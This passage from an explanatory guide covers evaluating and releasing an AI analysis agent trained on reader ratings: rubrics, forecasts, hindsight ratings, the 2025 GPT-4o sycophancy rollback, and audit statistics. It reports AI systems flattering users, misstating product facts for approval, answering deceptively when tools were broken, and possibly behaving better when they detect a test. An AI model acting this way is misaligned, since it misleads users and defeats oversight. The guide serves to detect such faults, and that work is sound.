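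Another reason to doubt that rubrics learned this way would catch such errors is that Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual mistakes before collecting preferences. This was reasonable because easy choices teach the model little, but the remaining choices gave it few opportunities to learn that a factual mistake should lower a score. The experts also judged usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question, and they did not rerun analyses.

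An analysis agent's operator could apply the same method to reader ratings to get an explicit list of what readers like. The list would help the operator spot a preference for confident headlines before training on the ratings, but the ratings would still not be evidence about statistical quality. To get rubrics that reward sound analysis, the operator should train the rubric writer on pairs of reports that experts have audited, including pairs in which one report has a serious error.

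### Rubrics built from evidence

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics from evidence instead of preferences. The system picks a topic, breaks it into narrower questions, and searches Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers for documents that answer them. It continues until it has small, specific points that a document can support, then turns the best ones into criteria and writes a research question that calls for them. Because the question is written last, the rubric tests only what the question asks for. An operator can also trace each factual criterion to a source. The system produced about 9,000 questions, with an average of seven criteria each. About 58% of the criteria were factual, and the rest concerned reasoning and comparison.

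The researchers tested the rubrics by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports, such as names and dates, with plausible falsehoods. A good rubric should give the original a higher score than the altered version. Rubrics built from evidence failed to do so for 46 pairs (6.1%). Rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results failed for 99 (13.2%).

Better criteria also made training more efficient. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on these rubrics averaged 68.3 across three benchmarks after about 750 hours of GPU time, while a similar earlier system took about 9,700 hours to reach 68.2. Some of the difference in time could come from hardware and slow web searches, but the new system also needed only about a seventh as many practice reports.

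The approach works when a document already contains the answer, but none does for a question such as how much a fare cut changed employment. For such questions, the operator can still check the many criteria that concern the analysis rather than the answer, such as whether the report mentions every specification that contradicted the headline result, by using the agent's own log. The operator can also give the agent simulated data with a known effect, so that a criterion such as "the interval contains the true effect" has a definite answer.

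Planting errors, as Zhu and colleagues did, is also a useful test of the rubric. The operator can take reports that have passed an audit, substitute an unfair comparison or delete the failed specifications, and check whether the rubric scores the original higher. Zhu and colleagues planted factual errors, which are probably easier to detect than errors of method, so their 6.1% may not apply here.

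Even a good rubric is a proxy for the quality of the analysis. If a criterion gives points for discussing large employers that closed, an agent can earn the points by mentioning closures in one sentence without accounting for them in its analysis. Experts should therefore keep auditing some of the reports with the highest rubric scores, and add criteria for the problems they find.

### Outcomes that arrive later

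Some reports contain claims that can be checked against later events. For each of these reports, the operator can have the agent attach a forecast with a probability and a date, then score the forecast when the date comes. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

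Suppose there is a 60% chance that the city's employment will be higher in a year. An agent that says 60% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, where lower is better. An agent that says 95% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36. Readers may prefer the more confident forecast, but over many forecasts an agent that reports the true probability gets the better score.

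A correct forecast doesn't show that the analysis behind it was sound. An agent might claim that lower fares raise employment, and correctly forecast a rise that happened because a new warehouse opened. Forecasts about new cases test a causal claim best, such as how employment will change in neighbourhoods where fares fall next year, compared with similar neighbourhoods where they don't. Agents can also improve their scores by forecasting only what is nearly certain, so they should all answer the same forecasting questions, chosen by somebody else.

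Revised data provide an easier test. Statistical agencies often publish early employment figures and correct them later, and the operator can rerun the saved code on the corrected figures with almost no effort. If the 2% rise in employment shrinks to 0.3%, the finding depended on errors in the early data. If the rise stays near 2%, that is only mildly reassuring, because the result of an unfair comparison would usually stay about the same too.

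Replication is the strongest of these tests and the most expensive. It repeats the analysis with new data, for example from another city that cut its fares. A single replication can still give the wrong answer. Suppose half of an agent's positive findings are true, and a replication confirms a true finding 80% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 5% of the time. A finding that replicates then has a 94% chance of being true, and one that fails to replicate still has a 17% chance. A failed replication is therefore strong evidence against a finding, but not proof. The second city may also differ from the first in ways that affect the result, such as how many residents ride the bus.

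These outcomes arrive too slowly to guide each update, and the operator may have replaced the agent several times before they are known. They are still useful for testing faster measures. If reports with high rubric scores replicate more often than others, the rubric is measuring something related to reliability. The operator can test reader ratings the same way, and has a reason to give them less weight if highly rated reports don't replicate more often. These tests work best if the operator chooses reports for replication at random, since people would otherwise choose the most striking ones.

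### Ratings given with hindsight

Readers' opinions are better evidence once the readers know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training chatbots to give advice, mainly about shopping. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but the user had to ask about them. A typical user wanted a television with 8K resolution. Some chatbots learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and others from ratings given after the user had found out whether the product met the requirement. During training, another language model played the users and rated the chatbots.

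The researchers also scored each user's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the highest score was 1.

When the chatbot learned from immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while users' real results got steadily worse and ended below zero. In one example, it said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly told the user that none did.

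The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product was suitable, and buyers could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
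| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An operator who saw only the immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots equally good. Those ratings correlated significantly with people's real results for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings, because training for immediate approval had made approval uninformative about those results.

The outcomes in training were simulated, but Liang and colleagues argue that simulation can still help because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. Describing a television as better than it is raises expectations, and therefore immediate ratings, but it doesn't change the simulated product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating even if the simulation is imperfect.

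That argument is weaker for a report on bus fares. The simulation of a television could use a table of its features, but simulating what cheaper fares do to employment would require the answer to the report's own question. If the model's output reflected the popular belief about fares, it would reward reports that agree with that belief. Real hindsight has a similar limit, because a council that cuts fares and then sees employment rise will probably be pleased with the report that recommended the cut, whatever caused the rise.

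An operator can adapt the method by showing readers existing facts that the report left out. A randomly chosen group could rate a report, read the auditor's findings or the full range of estimates, and then rate it again. For the bus-fare report, they might learn that 19 of 20 specifications showed no clear change. The operator would train on the second rating, and could use the drop from the first to identify reports that readers had initially rated too highly. Readers would only need to decide how much a fault mattered to them, without having to find it themselves.

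## Deciding whether to release an agent trained on ratings

An operator has to decide whether to release a new version of an agent even when its ratings, rubric scores and audits disagree. OpenAI faced a similar decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and later published a detailed account of why it chose wrongly.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them into one candidate. The April candidate included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's preliminary assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours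 agreeable answers. The assessment covered several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the user ratings.

Before release, the model did well on offline tests, which score its answers to a fixed set of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test. The company gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' vague objection and released the model.

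The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said trial users had also been more likely to return to the new version daily. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was itself one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. An operator should therefore audit its fallback version as well as the new one.

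### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Weighting long-term satisfaction would only partly help the operator of an analysis agent, since a reader who likes a false finding may go on liking it for years. In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when live trials look good.

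By August 2025, OpenAI was training directly against sycophancy by scoring responses for it and using the score as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052. In early live trials, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Training had pushed the model to do well on sycophancy scores, so the live figures are stronger evidence than the offline test, but OpenAI does not say whether a different grader produced them.

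OpenAI also uses feedback to look for faults. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI judges to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan stresses that mood is used to decide where to look and not as a training target. *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than an earlier one when tested on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

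*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes another new method, which forecasts a model's behaviour before release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model and had the new model rewrite the last reply. AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as concealing uncertainty, and the researchers repeated the count on real conversations after release. The rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The forecast got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts got it right in seven.

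The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and one habit was 21 times as common as predicted. None of the 20 categories is specifically about sycophancy, although two cover reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence.

The commercial pressure remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An operator under such pressure will find it hard to reject a popular version unless it has agreed beforehand on the grounds for rejecting one.

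### Fix the criteria in advance

Before anyone compares the versions, the operator should write down what the new one has to achieve. For the agent that wrote the bus-fare report, the list might be:

1. The audits rule out a rise of five percentage points or more in the rate of serious errors.
2. The agent does not report effects in data that contain none more often than the old version does.
3. Its conclusions do not change with the audience's apparent opinion.
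4. Readers understand its findings at least as well as before.
5. No auditor has an unresolved objection.

The operator can use approval to choose between two versions that meet all five criteria, but approval can't make up for failing one, so the list deliberately omits it. The list includes the fifth criterion because an expert's unease may point to a fault that nobody has a test for, as it did at OpenAI. To keep this criterion from becoming an arbitrary veto, the auditor should name the reports that caused concern, and the operator should build a test for the suspected fault before deciding.

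The rules also have to cover repeated attempts. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, an operator who retrains and retests equally bad versions has about a 40% chance of passing one within ten attempts. The same problem arises when an agent tries 20 specifications. Each attempt needs new questions, and the release record should list the failed attempts.

### Compare both versions on the same questions

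Both versions should analyse the same data to answer the same questions, chosen at random from the agent's recent work. Invented test questions are riskier, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a model classify transcripts by whether they came from tests. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard test suites as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of real conversations with a rewritten reply.

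If the agent normally picks its own questions, the operator should also let each version choose freely and compare the topics. Testing only on a fixed list of questions would not reveal a drift towards popular or uncontroversial subjects.

Testing a third version, with every other change in the update but no training on ratings, helps to identify what causes errors. If it makes fewer errors than the full update, training on ratings is the likely cause of the difference. If both make more errors than the old version, the operator should look at the other changes. The operator should still audit the full update, since OpenAI's changes had looked fine one at a time.

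Auditors should not know which version wrote a report. Software can remove version names and put every report into the same template, but a cheerful style may still reveal the new version. Asking auditors at the end to guess which version wrote each report shows whether the blinding worked.

### Planted errors and data with no effect

Auditors miss errors too, so the operator should include some reports with planted errors and count how many the auditors find. It should plant the same errors in reports by both versions, because training on approval may have made the new version's errors harder to spot, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

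Suppose serious errors rise from 10% of reports to 15%. Auditors find 80% of the errors planted in the old version's reports but only 60% of those planted in the new version's. They will then flag 8% of the old version's reports and 9% of the new one's, so the rise almost disappears. Dividing by the detection rates recovers it:

8% / 0.8 = 10%

9% / 0.6 = 15%

The accuracy of this correction depends on the planted errors being about as hard to find as the agent's own, so a statistician should model the planted errors on mistakes from earlier audits.

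The operator can also plant faults in the agent's data and tools. For example, it might delete a year of employment figures or duplicate some records, then check whether the agent mentions the problem. OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-5. When it removed the images from questions about charts, its older o3 model gave deceptive answers 87% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning model 9%. With broken browsing tools, the figures were 61% and 11%. But OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 in training for admitting that it couldn't complete tasks like these, so the model may be less candid about unfamiliar faults. An operator should keep some kinds of fault out of training and use them only in release tests.

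Shuffled data contain no real effect, so software can count any reported effect as a false positive, and the test can be large. Detecting a rise in false positives from 5%, the rate for one planned test, to 8% takes about 1,050 datasets per version. At the $1.68 per report that Miao and colleagues paid, that would cost about $1,800 per version. An agent could pass by never reporting an effect, so other datasets should contain a real effect of known size.

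### Reverse the audience

To see whether the agent tells readers what they want to hear, the operator can give it the same question and data with two different briefs. One says the report is for a group campaigning for a bus fare subsidy, and the other says it is for a group opposed to the subsidy. The explanation may differ, because the groups may need different background, but the estimate, conclusion and stated confidence should not.

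An agent can reach different conclusions from the same brief, so the operator also needs to know how often this happens. If the conclusion changes in 8% of repeated runs and 20% of the reversals, the audience accounts for roughly 12 percentage points. Changes towards the audience's view suggest sycophancy, while changes in both directions suggest that the agent is sensitive to wording.

An agent could pass this test and still be biased if it absorbed its usual readers' opinion in training and ignores the brief. Reversing the data can reveal this bias. In a copy of the bus-fare data, the operator swaps the labels on the neighbourhoods with many riders and those with few, so that a relative rise in employment becomes a fall. If the agent reports the rise in 45 of 50 original datasets but the fall in only 30 of the 50 reversed copies, it is demanding more evidence for the unpopular answer. Some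 extra caution is defensible if earlier research points to a rise, but the agent should explain that caution in its report.

### How many audits it takes

Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 10% of its reports, and the operator wants to be able to detect a rise to 15%. The number of audited reports needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

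= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Larger rises take far fewer audits:

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Audits per version |
|---|---|
| 12% | 3,800 |
| 15% | 680 |
| 20% | 200 |
| 25% | 100 |

Detecting a small rise in approval takes more observations than the audits do. By the same formula, a rise from 70% to 72% requires about 8,000 votes per version. But readers vote for free, and at 80 votes per report, 100 reports per version would supply enough. Votes on the same report tend to agree, so the operator should spread them over more reports than that, which is still inexpensive. In contrast, if an audit takes four hours, the 1,360 audits for both versions would take one statistician about three years.

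A team can therefore easily reach its release meeting with a precise estimate of approval and only a rough estimate of the error rate. Treating that rough estimate as no evidence of harm would be a mistake, similar to the one OpenAI made with its testers' unease.

Auditing both versions on the same questions reduces the number of audits needed if the versions tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose both make a serious error on 7% of questions, only the old version makes one on 3%, and only the new version makes one on 8%. The error rates are still 10% and 15%, but about 340 questions are now enough. Combining the audits with a cheap check, as described earlier, can reduce the number further.

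### What a team with fewer audits can conclude

If an operator audits 100 reports from each version and the versions don't share questions, the operator has only about a 19% chance of detecting a rise in the share of faulty reports from 10% to 15%. Suppose the auditors find ten faulty reports from the old version and 15 from the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of four points to a rise of 14. The operator can conclude that the share has probably not risen by more than 14 points, which is much weaker than concluding that it has not risen.

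This is why the first criterion requires audits to rule out a rise in the error rate. If a version could pass whenever audits failed to find a rise, an operator could pass almost any version by auditing very little. But ruling out a rise takes many audits. Even if both versions have a true error rate of 10%, an operator needs about 560 audits of each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point rise.

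Small audits are better for finding new kinds of fault than for comparing fault rates, and they can also show that a fault is rare. If auditors check 100 reports and find no invented results, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reports contain any, provided the auditors would have noticed them.

A team that can't do enough audits can also keep the old version's analysis and release only the new writing model. Auditors then need to check only whether the text describes that analysis fairly, which takes much less time than checking the analysis itself.

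### Compare the ratings with the audits

The operator can also use the audited reports to check whether ratings still reflect quality. Suppose readers approved of 72% of the old version's sound reports and 62% of its faulty ones, but approve of 78% of both with the new version. Approval has risen, but a thumbs-up no longer helps distinguish sound reports from faulty ones. Liang and colleagues saw something similar in the chatbot they trained on immediate ratings. If this happens, the operator should stop training on these ratings, even if the error rate has not changed yet. With only 10 or 15 faulty reports in the sample, the comparison will be rough, so it is worth repeating as audits accumulate.

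Other patterns also call for a closer look:

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Approval rises while audit scores stay flat | Better presentation, if comprehension rises too; otherwise a more pleasing style or conclusion |
| An AI judge's scores rise but experts' scores do not | The agent has learned the judge's preferences |
| Auditors find fewer of the planted errors | The new version's writing makes faults harder to see |
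| The agent finds more effects in shuffled data | It is searching harder for striking results |
| Fewer reports find "no clear change" | The agent is avoiding null results, or questions likely to produce them |
| Experts are uneasy although every score is good | A fault that none of the tests measures |

Each of these could have more than one cause. For example, the agent might report fewer null results because it has become better at choosing questions. Testing it on the known-effect datasets would help to check this.

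### Release in stages, with a rule for stopping

A version that meets the criteria should still begin with a small share of reports, while the old version writes the rest. The operator also needs a stopping rule, set in advance so that enthusiasm for the new version can't influence it. One option is to audit 50 of the new version's reports at random each month and pause it if ten or more have serious errors. If the true error rate is still 10%, the rule will cause a false alarm in about 2.5% of months. If the rate has doubled to 20%, the rule has a 56% chance of triggering in the first month and an 80% chance within two. A rise to 15% would trigger it in only about one month in five, so the operator should also pool the audits from several months.

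Some findings should stop a release immediately, however rare they are. These include an invented result, a specification missing from the log, and any sign that the agent behaves differently when it expects an audit.

When OpenAI withdrew its update, the flattering model stopped answering people, but an analysis agent's reports stay online after the operator restores the old version, and other people may already have cited them. The operator should record which version wrote each report so that, after a rollback, it can label the affected reports, recheck them and publish corrections.
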